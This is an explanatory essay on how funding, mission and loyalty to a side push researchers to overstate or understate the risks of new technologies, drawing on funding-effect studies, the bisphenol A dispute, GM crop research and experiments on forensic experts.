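# How institutional incentives lead researchers to overstate or understate the risks of new technologies

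## What a risk claim is and how an interested source can bend it

Much of what the public hears about the risks of a new technology comes from people whose employers gain or lose depending on the answer. A company that sells a chemical tests it for toxicity. A government agency that promotes a field of research also reports on how safe the field is. Scientists sit on panels that judge the dangers of experiments they want to run themselves. Some organisations exist to warn of dangers, and their income depends on others taking those dangers seriously. These incentives can push researchers to understate risks, which protects sales and the freedom to work, or to overstate them, which can bring attention, funds and authority. Historians, social scientists and philosophers have studied how these incentives affect what researchers say about risk.

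In 1974, molecular biologists who had learned to join DNA from different species asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Molecular biologists then advised the US National Institutes of Health on safety rules for the work, and by 1982 the agency had relaxed most of them.

The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to speed research on materials measured in billionths of a metre. The initiative also reports how much federal money goes to studying the risks of these materials. Outside analysts who did their own count of the projects reached much smaller totals.

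From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon projected how much fossil fuels would warm the planet, but the company's later public statements stressed doubt. Critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that has assessed warming since 1988, of both exaggerating and understating the danger.

### Hazard, exposure and the risk estimate

A hazard is something's capacity to cause harm. Exposure is how much, how often and for how long people or other living things come into contact with it. A risk estimate combines the two into a judgement of how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Acid in a sealed bottle is a serious hazard but a small risk while the seal holds.

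In *About Risk Assessment*, an archived guide for the public, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains that assessors measure the contamination, work out how much of it reaches people, and combine that figure with the chemical's toxicity. The EPA takes this framework from a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report that split the work into four steps: identifying the hazard, finding how the harm grows with the dose, measuring exposure, and characterising the resulting risk.

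An invented example shows where judgement comes in. Suppose that a new coating for food packaging sheds traces of a chemical, and that each microgram a person swallows daily adds one chance in a million of cancer over a lifetime. An assessor who assumes that ten million people each swallow two micrograms a day will estimate 20 extra cancers. Another, who assumes that they all eat as much packaged food as the heaviest users and so swallow ten micrograms, will estimate 100. The two agree about the hazard but differ over exposure, on which the data may well be thin. The EPA's guide says that data usually run short at one step or another and that "all risk estimates are uncertain to some degree". Even the toxicity figure often starts from studies of rats, and the agency's assessors commonly apply an uncertainty factor to allow for the difference between rats and people.

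### Interests and bias

People have a conflict of interest when they have a stake in the answer they give. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee on medical research defined a conflict as a set of circumstances that exists whether or not the stake influences anyone. Professionals often resent the label and ask others to judge their work instead. The committee answered that outsiders can seldom reconstruct a person's motives, and that people competent to check the work may not be able to do so until the damage has happened. It also counted promotion and recognition among the interests that can distort judgement. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting. Krimsky (2010) argued in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* that money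 also deserves close attention because financial ties have tended to stay hidden, whereas scientists' attachment to a theory or cause usually shows in their writing.

The funding effect is a measured tendency of studies to reach findings that suit whoever paid for them. Krimsky (2012), in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*, traced the idea to the mid-1980s, when social scientists compared drug studies funded by companies with those funded by governments and nonprofit organisations. Krimsky told the reporter of *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect appears "on a population scale", so the name of a sponsor does not settle whether a given study is wrong. Good technique does not rule the effect out either, because the association with the sponsor's interest holds independently of methodological quality, according to the review of earlier work in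 *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*.

Mission bias is a tilt in judgement that comes from an organisation's purpose rather than a sponsor's commercial stake. The nearest established term is "white hat bias", which Cope and Allison (2010), in *White Hat Bias*, used for distortion in the service of "what may be perceived to be righteous ends". They documented it in how obesity researchers reported evidence on sugary drinks and breastfeeding. The Catalog of Bias entry *White hat bias* warns that it is hard to detect, because a slanted reading of the evidence looks like an effort to protect health. Mission bias is broader. For example, officials whose job is to advance a technology may sincerely believe in it and so lean towards reassurance.

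### Four kinds of source

Companies, expert panels, promoting agencies and risk-focused institutes can each benefit from exaggerating a risk or from playing it down, although readers might expect institutes to exaggerate and the other three to play risks down. A promoting agency is a public body that is charged with advancing a technology and also assesses or reports on its safety. A risk-focused institute is an organisation whose purpose, staff and funding depend on a risk being taken seriously.

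| Source | What it can gain from alarm | What it can gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet; investors impressed by a powerful product; a name for candour | Sales, fewer lawsuits, lighter regulation |
| Promoting agency | A budget for safety research; cover against blame if harm follows | Public acceptance and continued funds for the technology |
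| Expert panel | A larger say in policy; grants for members who study the danger | Freedom for members to carry on with their own work |
| Risk-focused institute | Donations, staff, press coverage, political influence | Access to companies and officials; a claim to have solved the problem |

Whether a source gains more from overstating or understating a risk depends on its circumstances. A company with one product and a pending lawsuit has a strong incentive to play down the risk, but the same company may welcome strict rules once it has built the laboratory needed to comply with them.

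### The path of a claim

The maker of the packaging coating wants to say that the coating is safe at the levels people are exposed to, and an institute that campaigns against food chemicals wants to say that it isn't. Either can support its conclusion without making a false statement.

A source can bend a risk claim before collecting any data, by choosing which question to study. The company can pay for studies of how well the coating preserves food, or of other substances in the diet that cause cancer. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed the literature on eight industries, from gambling to fossil fuels, and found that all eight paid for research on questions that were safe for the sponsor. Tobacco companies, for instance, funded work on hormones and "nervous tension" as causes of cancer. According to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention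 on conflicts of interest*, the sugar industry paid for research between 1959 and 1971 on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. A count of projects sponsored by food companies, cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that 40% were on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. The research in such projects may be competent. According to Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4*, researchers who study funding effects seldom fault the way scientists carry out the work, and find the sponsor's influence in the framing of the question and the interpretation of the results. The campaigning institute can also choose a question that suits it, by studying whether the chemical causes tumours at any dose but not what dose people get.

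A study's design determines what it can find. A three-month test on rats will miss a cancer that takes two years to appear, and a test at a thousand times the dietary dose may find harm that no one will suffer from eating the food. Legg and colleagues cite a mining company in Papua New Guinea that systematically underestimated the harm from its mine, partly because it did not measure certain variables.

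The choice of comparison can change the verdict even when the measurements are sound. The new coating looks like an improvement when compared with an older one that sheds more of the chemical, but like a needless danger when compared with glass. Drug companies have often taken advantage of this. In a 2006 overview of clinical trials, most of those with industry funding compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, so they could not show whether a competitor's drug was better.

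An interested source can bend a risk claim through choices made in analysing the data. Legg and colleagues describe how scientists at a firm working for the beryllium industry took the data from a study that linked the metal to lung cancer and altered some parameters, after which the rise in cancer was no longer statistically significant. The industry then used the revised result against independent evidence of harm. Analysts have this freedom even without a sponsor. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and their answers ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau also found that teams favourable to immigration tended to get more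 favourable results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) disputed this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, attributing the link to two modelling choices and a coding error that in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams. Borjas and Breznau called the charge of a coding error false in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). Neither side denies the wide spread of answers, which gives an interested analyst plenty to choose from.

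An interested source can then bend a risk claim by choosing what to publish. It can suppress findings, as the tobacco company Philip Morris did when its research on rats began to point to nicotine's addictiveness. The company ordered its scientist to close the laboratory and never publish the work. A source can also publish the same findings repeatedly, as when one trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names.

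*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to examine how far selective sharing of real results can mislead people. Its scientists choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Scientists test the treatment they currently favour, share the results with their neighbours, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Policy makers run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse treatment. Under many settings the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Weatherall and colleagues concluded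 that misleading the public does not require fraud, which is riskier and often less effective than selective sharing. However, the model's policy makers are easy to fool because they take every result at face value, sometimes count the same one twice, and never allow for the propagandist's selection.

The public summary is the last stage and usually the only one that outsiders see. A study too small to detect harm can truthfully report that it "found no evidence of harm". Scientists also summarise one another's work selectively. Among 437 articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19, 55.8% mentioned only its benefits and 6.4% only its harms. Catalog of Bias reads this as consistent with white hat bias, since researchers badly wanted a treatment, but allows that optimism or the preferences of journal editors may have contributed. It also cites an example of overstated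 risk, a study whose abstract presented vaping as a cause of heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks in the data had happened years before the patients began to vape. The journal later retracted the study.

### What an outsider can learn from an alarm

A more wary listener than the policy makers in the model would ask what the speaker stood to lose. A claim against interest is a statement that harms the interests of whoever makes it, and courts have long given such statements extra weight. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who confessed and named Fredel Williamson as the owner. Justice O'Connor wrote that reasonable people, even rather dishonest ones, tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they say. However, only the damaging remarks deserve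 the extra weight, because mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie. Justice Ginsburg was more suspicious because the police had caught Harris red-handed, so he lost little by admitting his part and could hope for leniency by blaming someone else.

Both cautions apply to claims about risk. If the maker of the coating reports that the chemical seeps into fatty food, and adds that its new sealing layer fixes the problem, there is extra reason to believe the admission, but not the claim about the sealing layer. Even the admission may not be against the company's interest if it creates a market for the sealing layer.

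Ordinary readers seem to make some allowance for a source's bias. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. According to figures released by Brown University (2011), the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post* each moved about 3% of their readers in 2000 with endorsements that were unlikely given their usual leanings. The predictable endorsements of Gore by the *New York Times* and Bush by the *Dallas Morning News* moved less than 1%. These shifts in voting intentions are small, and newspaper readers have years of experience with their paper's politics, whereas few people have such experience with a toxicology laboratory.

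Bayes' rule shows how large the allowance should be. Suppose that an outsider, perhaps a legislator, believes that 10% of hazards of a certain kind are serious. Among 1,000 such hazards, then, 100 are serious and 900 harmless. A neutral tester raises the alarm in 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the harmless ones, which makes 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. An outsider who hears one of these alarms should put the chance that the hazard is serious at 90 in 180:

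P(serious | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

Now suppose a risk-focused institute raises the alarm in 90% of serious cases and 60% of harmless ones. A company that stands to lose from alarm raises it in only 30% of serious cases and 5% of harmless ones. A company that benefits from alarm, because it attracts investors or brings favourable rules, raises it in 30% of serious cases and 20% of harmless ones.

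| Source | Alarms over the 100 serious hazards | Alarms over the 900 harmless hazards | Chance the hazard is serious after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1% |
| Risk-focused institute | 90 | 540 | 14% | 3% |
| Company that loses by alarm | 30 | 45 | 40% | 8% |
| Company that gains by alarm | 30 | 180 | 14% | 9% |

An alarm is stronger evidence the more times likelier it is when the hazard is serious than when it is not. That ratio is nine for the neutral tester, six for the company that loses by an alarm, and one and a half for both the institute and the company that gains. An alarm from either of the last two therefore raises the outsider's estimate that the hazard is serious from 10% to 14%, though the two sources have very different habits. The institute's silence is informative because it rarely fails to warn of a serious hazard,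 whereas a company's silence barely lowers the initial 10% estimate.

A biased source can even be more useful than a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) takes up the political scientist Randall Calvert's argument that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader information that a neutral adviser cannot. The arithmetic supports this if the adviser's bias is strong enough. If the reluctant company raised a false alarm in only 1% of harmless cases, its alarm would raise the outsider's estimate of the probability of harm to 77%, compared with 50% for the neutral tester's alarm.

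Someone who hears a single alarm, however, cannot tell which row of the table it came from. The institute and the neutral tester differ in how they treat the 900 harmless hazards, and one case is almost no evidence of that difference. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose 2022 book on bias Kishore (2024) reviewed, treats bias as typically "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness", and accepts that a biased process can produce an unbiased outcome. In the example, 90 of the institute's 630 alarms are right, so an alarm raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 14%. That is weak evidence, but ignoring the institute altogether would also be a mistake.

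People can make systematic errors without favouring an interest. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects to Kelly with the example of a basketball referee who always gets a certain foul wrong, but equally often against both teams. Toxicologists might likewise overrate the danger of every chemical, their sponsors' as well as their rivals', because their standard test is poor. To attribute errors to an interest, an observer has to show that they tend to favour it. People may also honestly choose to accept frequent false alarms because they think a missed danger is far worse than a needless warning, as a householder might prefer an oversensitive smoke detector. These warnings do harm when listeners take "this might be serious" to mean "this is serious".

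Calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how often it is right. A legislator who gives the institute's alarms a 14% chance of being correct is well calibrated if about one in seven turns out to be correct. Checking this requires a record of many claims whose outcomes are known. For new technologies, that record builds up slowly, and people who heed a warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

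## How a sponsor's money changes published findings

Researchers can measure a funding effect by comparing studies of similar questions that had different funders, without waiting to learn which claims prove right. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have made hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. Most concern drug trials, which tend to follow similar designs and name their funders.

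*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review from the nonprofit medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Both intervals exclude 1, which would mean no difference. If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 industry-sponsored studies would find the same.

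Cochrane's estimate for harm is much less certain, because only four papers had compared findings on side effects. The interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies might be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report reassuring results. Most direct evidence about harm comes from smaller collections of studies in other fields.

### Reading an odds ratio

In *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006) gathered 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels and mental performance. Huss and colleagues checked whether each article contained at least one statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the radiation did nothing.

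| Who paid | Found an effect | Found none | Share finding an effect | Odds of finding an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 4 | 8 | 33% | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Public agencies or charities | 9 | 2 | 82% | 9 / 2 = 4.5 |

Industry-funded studies were 41% as likely as the others to find an effect (33% against 82%). The odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 4.5, or 0.11, which does not mean they were 11% as likely. Counting the studies that found no effect gives 67% for industry and 18% for the others, a risk ratio of 3.7 and an odds ratio of 9. Odds ratios are always further from 1 than risk ratios, and the gap is wide when the outcome is common. With only 23 studies in the comparison, the interval around the odds ratio of 0.11 runs from 0.02 to 0.78.

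Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. In 1998 a BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to call passive smoking harmless. This misread the result, because the 88 was an odds ratio. If 10% of the independent reviews had reached that conclusion, an odds ratio of 88 would put the figure for tobacco-linked reviews at about 91%, which is nine times as likely and still a very large difference. Three quarters of the articles also did not disclose who had funded them, so few readers could have taken the funding into account.

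The passive smoking comparison is unusually informative because other evidence has since established that passive smoking is harmful, which shows which group was wrong. The phone comparison can't be checked in that way. Huss and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear which type of funding leads to the most accurate estimates". They added that public agencies might favour researchers with an environmentalist agenda, and that a measurable effect on the body is not necessarily a danger to health.

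Counting the studies that report at least one significant effect is also a crude measure. A study that tests ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, and one that tests 17 has a 58% chance. Industry studies reported a median of 17.5 outcomes and public ones a median of 10, so chance alone should have produced effects in more of the industry studies. But outcomes in real studies overlap, which lowers both percentages, and the 33% of industry studies that reported an effect may be close to what chance would produce. The 82% of public studies that did so is harder to attribute to chance. Either the radiation has some effect, or researchers without industry money preferred to publish positive results.

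### Where the tilt enters

As earlier work had suggested, sloppy technique does not explain the funding effect. Cochrane found no difference between industry trials and others in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. The effect must come from choices that the standard checklists for bias do not cover.

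A sponsor's money can affect findings through the choice of comparison, such as a placebo or too low a dose of a rival drug. It can also affect which outcomes are measured. Among the phone experiments that Huss and colleagues analyzed, none of the 12 funded by industry tested mental performance, while 11 of the 25 with public or mixed funding did. Five of the industry experiments measured hormone levels, which none of the other 25 did. The gap in results between funders remained when Huss and colleagues adjusted for type of outcome, study quality and other differences, but they had so few studies that they could adjust for only one factor at a time.

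Selective publication is harder to detect, because a comparison of published articles cannot include unpublished ones. Registering a study before it begins is meant to prevent this. Tobacco companies buried unwelcome findings, as Philip Morris did with its research on rats, and also tried to change the standards for scientific research, according to a European Environment Agency chapter.

The write-up can also go further than the data. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83). The phone experiments offer a small example. Four of the 12 industry articles reported a significant effect in the abstract, but ten presented their results as showing no effect, so at least two must have set a significant finding aside. That may have been reasonable, since one positive result among many can easily be due to chance. However, none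 of the 12 titles announced an effect, and five stated that there was no effect.

### Different sponsors, different questions

Companies may also get more favorable findings because they study different things. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, measured how much of the funding effect this explains. They studied crops modified to make an insecticidal toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. They collected 672 articles on how well the crops control pests (efficacy) and how long they do so before the insects become resistant (durability). The researchers could establish for 579 articles whether a seed company had employed an author or provided funds. Two of the researchers classified the findings without seeing the authors' names or the funding sources.

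| Articles with findings that suit the company | Company tie | No company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Durability | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both topics | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

Overall, articles with a company tie were 49% more likely to have favourable findings, a difference of 18 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the choice of topic. Efficacy studies usually report favourable findings, and they made up 51% of the articles with a tie but only 30% of the rest. Multiplying that 21-point difference by the gap in favourable findings between efficacy and durability studies with a tie (69% against 38%) gives about 7 of the 18 points.

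The rest comes from differences within each topic. The gap is 15 points for efficacy and 9 for durability, or about 12 points when weighted by the mix of topics in the tied articles. (The two parts add up to slightly more than 18 because they interact.) Choosing safe questions accounts for roughly a third of the effect, so something else explains why company-linked and independent researchers report different results on the same question.

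Company-linked studies may report more favorable results for reasons other than distortion. Guillemaud and colleagues point out that company-linked researchers may have tested better crops, or worked in laboratories rather than fields. Favorable results could also lead to company ties. A company might prefer to leave its name off a disappointing study, and academics might be readier to offer company scientists co-authorship when the results are good. Either practice would create a funding effect without changing any study's results.

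### The quarrel over bisphenol A

Defenders of industry research often reply that it follows stricter protocols, an argument they have pressed hardest over bisphenol A, a building block of hard plastics and food-can linings that can act like the hormone oestrogen. *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 found significant effects, while none of the 11 with industry funding did. The paper contrasted this with an earlier review by the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, paid for by the American Plastics Council, which had judged the evidence weak after considering only 19 studies. But vom Saal was not neutral, because his own laboratory had reported one of the best-known low-dose effects, enlarged prostates in male mice exposed in the womb.

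Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the main industry studies at a contract laboratory, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) as the kind of study regulators need. They followed official test guidelines, gave the chemical in food, as people receive it, and used 28 or 30 animals of each sex per dose in each generation, while the mouse study from vom Saal's laboratory had used six or seven males per group. Tyl's animals showed harm only at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day or more, thousands of times the doses in the mouse study. Two larger experiments had also failed to reproduce the enlarged prostates.

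Tyl also cited a two-generation rat study, funded by the Japanese health ministry, that followed the guidelines and found no effects at low doses. This supports the defence, since it suggests that the type of protocol, and not only the sponsor, explains why the two sets of findings differ.

Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) criticised the study protocols in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*. Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules on record-keeping, equipment and animal care that the US government introduced in 1978 after finding misconduct at private testing companies. In 1983 a court convicted three men from one of those companies, Industrial Bio-Test, of doctoring data. The rules make fraud harder, but they do not require an experiment to be sensitive enough to detect the harm. According to Myers and colleagues, the rats in one of Tyl's studies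 responded to ethinylestradiol, a strong oestrogen used in the contraceptive pill, only at more than 100 times the dose women take. Such insensitive rats could hardly reveal the effects of a weak oestrogen.

The two sides also disagreed about the failed replications. Both experiments had included a positive control, a group given a known oestrogenic drug to show that the test could detect an effect. The drug had no effect in either. Myers and colleagues concluded that the experiments had failed. Tyl replied that nobody had ever replicated the drug's supposed low-dose effect on the prostate, so its absence did not show a fault in the test. Myers and colleagues cited a study from 2000 as independent confirmation of the original mouse findings. A 2011 review, *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, agreed with Tyl about the animals' sensitivity. It also noted that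 vom Saal's laboratory had closed its colony of the original mouse strain, which ruled out an exact repeat.

Academic researchers acknowledged some flaws in their own literature. Scientific American's *Toxicology* describes a blood test for bisphenol A that could overestimate its concentration. The researchers had noticed this problem themselves but did not consider it fatal.

In 2007 and 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its safe daily intake on Tyl's studies. It later cut the limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* suggested that a lack of studies designed to detect low-dose effects may have fuelled the controversy. US agencies tried to settle it by combining a two-year guideline study with experiments by 12 academic groups, but scientists still disagree about what the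 results mean.

Counting results by funder cannot settle the dispute, because industry paid for large guideline studies and governments mostly paid for small exploratory ones. The gap between 0% and 90% is far too large to be chance, but it could come from insensitive tests in the industry studies, a preference for positive findings from small samples in the government ones, or both. Studies with the same protocol and different sponsors would distinguish between these explanations, and the Japanese study is a rare example.

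### Paid by a company or employed by one

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, looked separately at company funding and company employment in 94 articles on the safety and nutritional value of genetically modified food. All 41 articles with an author employed by an interested company favoured the product. So did 39 of the 51 articles without such an author (76%), excluding two neutral ones. Company funding showed no association with the findings. Five of the six articles with such funding were favourable (83%), as were 29 of 37 without it (78%).

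Six articles are too few to conclude that salaries bias researchers but grants do not. Even if all six had been favourable, the same test would have given a p-value of 0.27, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Also, only seven of the 41 articles with an industry author declared any funding. The author's company had presumably paid for many of the others, but Diels and colleagues had to leave articles with undeclared funding out of the comparison.

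The uniformly favorable findings of company authors also have an innocent explanation. A seed company that has already dropped its unpromising plants will mostly publish on the ones that passed its own tests. Diels and colleagues also considered that companies may join only research likely to favor their products, and that researchers may design studies to suit an employer. Counting outcomes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

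*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. They did so in 91% of trials with an industry-employed author and 79% of trials without one. The odds ratio is 2.9 for both comparisons, but favourable results were only about 15% more common in relative terms. Companies that pay for a whole trial probably also tend to put their own staff on it, so these separate comparisons cannot show whether funding or authorship matters more. Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials analysed only by company staff and 87% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

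Independent partners may help limit a sponsor's influence on findings, though the evidence comes from only a few studies. Of the 14 phone experiments with both industry and independent funding, ten found an effect, close to the rate for purely publicly funded ones. This group also had the best methods. In eight of the 14, neither the volunteers nor the assessors knew who was being exposed, compared with one of the 12 funded only by industry.

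### Critics with interests of their own

People who campaign against a product also pay for research. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* examined 35 studies that critics of genetically modified food often cite. All 35 declared no competing interests, but four had a conflict through their funding or their authors' affiliations. Three of these came from the group of the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, with support from an organisation whose own funder had backed campaigns against modified crops. Another 17 did not disclose their funding. The remaining 40% had no identifiable conflict, compared with 58% of 698 studies in the literature supporting the safety of these foods. Guillemaud and colleagues noted that the author who produced the 58% figure worked for ChileBio, an organisation that developers of modified crops fund.

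Séralini's group argued in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* that critics of its study of genetically modified maize and a herbicide had conflicts of interest. Three quarters of the comments the journal received in the week after the study appeared came from plant biologists, several of whom turned out to hold patents on modified organisms. Employees of Monsanto, which sold both the maize and the herbicide, at first declared no conflict of interest. These interests did not make the criticisms wrong, and the journal later retracted the study.

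Four studies are too few to measure whether funding from those who benefit from alarm leads researchers to overstate risks, and the larger comparisons could not measure this either. Guillemaud and colleagues wanted to test whether ties to opponents of modified crops were associated with unfavourable findings, but found no such ties among the employers or declared funders of the researchers whose papers they reviewed. Huss and colleagues excluded the one phone study whose sponsor would have gained from alarm, a company that sold radiation shielding.

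Nearly all the measured funding effects favour the product, and studies of harm show that they lead to understatement. These effects are easier to measure because companies pay for much of the research on their own products, their names are easy to find on articles, and the results they would prefer are easy to define. Businesses that profit from fear of a product seldom fund enough studies to compare, and campaigners may be committed to a position without being paid. The lack of a measured funding effect towards alarm is therefore little evidence of how often interested sources exaggerate. Research on court experts and psychotherapists provides better evidence because it measures the influence of loyalty to a side.

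## How a mission to warn, or loyalty to a side, changes judgement

In American trials, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to judge how dangerous an offender is, and the opposing experts' judgements often favour the side that hired them. This doesn't prove that working for a side changes their judgement, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues got round this problem by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, after deceiving some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others into thinking they worked for the defence.

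### The same files for both sides

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes a study in which researchers offered experienced experts two days of free training in return for paid work a few weeks later. The training covered two standard risk tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which relies heavily on the expert's judgement, and the more structured Static-99. When the experts returned, each met a lawyer who was secretly working for the researchers. A lawyer posing as defence counsel might remark that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. The experts were then paid $400 to score files from real cases. Only four of the 108 guessed the truth, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

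On the Psychopathy Checklist, where a score of 30 or more usually signals danger, the prosecution's experts gave all three main offenders about three points more on average than the defence's experts did. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the prosecution's expert would then give the higher score in about 73 of every 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if the side made no difference. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29%, a gap that ordinary disagreement should produce in fewer than 3%. The Static-99 scores differed in the same direction but by less. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* notes that not every expert leaned towards the side that hired them.

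This experiment is the clearest evidence that loyalty to a side can change expert judgement. The experts all read the same files, so differences in the facts can't explain the gap between the two sides' judgements. Lawyers' choice of experts can't explain it either, because the researchers decided who worked for which side. Both sides paid the same amount, but money may still have had some influence, since the lawyer hinted at future paid work and some experts may have wanted to please him. Because no expert worked for a neutral court, the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts overstated the risk, the defence's experts understated it, or both.

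Murrie told Pacific Standard that each group of experts thought others were prone to this bias. Public employees blamed private practitioners, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes one team that swayed mock experts with letters from the two sides and another that tried this and failed. In the paper's own online experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students read about a child sexual abuse case on behalf of the defence, the victim's side or the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement. Loyalty may affect which evidence an expert emphasises even when the overall judgement stays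 the same. A method from intelligence analysis, in which people test each piece of evidence against several hypotheses at once, did not reduce this difference in emphasis. The participants had less reason for loyalty than Murrie's experts, since they never met a lawyer and received at most a voucher for a few euros. The experiment also fell short of its planned 206 participants, so it may have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

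### Choosing people who already agree

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to work for, and their beliefs influence the choice. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would take death penalty cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Of these, 140 would work for any of the three and 42 for none. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The 18 were the most opposed to the death penalty, scoring 2.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 for those willing to work for anyone. Neal measured only what people said they would do, but the survey suggests that experts' beliefs influence which side they work for before loyalty to that side can affect their judgement.

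The same sorting can bias a risk-focused institute even if all its staff are sincere. Suppose 20 of 100 toxicologists think the chemical in the packaging coating is dangerous. If 10 of those 20 would take a job at an institute that campaigns against food chemicals, but only 4 of the other 80 would, then about 70% of the institute's applicants think the chemical is dangerous, compared with 20% of all toxicologists, even though nobody has changed their mind.

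An institute that warns about food chemicals needs donations to pay its staff, and its donors give because they worry about those chemicals. A frightening report gives them a reason to give again, whereas a finding that a chemical is harmless may persuade them to stop. An institute that studies hundreds of chemicals can clear one and move on to the next, but one founded to fight a single chemical would lose its reason to exist if it found that chemical harmless. Bodies that monitor nanotechnology or test AI systems face similar pressures, which are weaker for those with more purposes.

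University researchers can also face penalties for saying that a product is safe. According to *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?*, food scientists who work with companies risk social stigma and exclusion from expert committees. The article suggests this as one reason academics might lean against sweeteners, but calls its explanations "pure guesswork".

### Faith in a therapy

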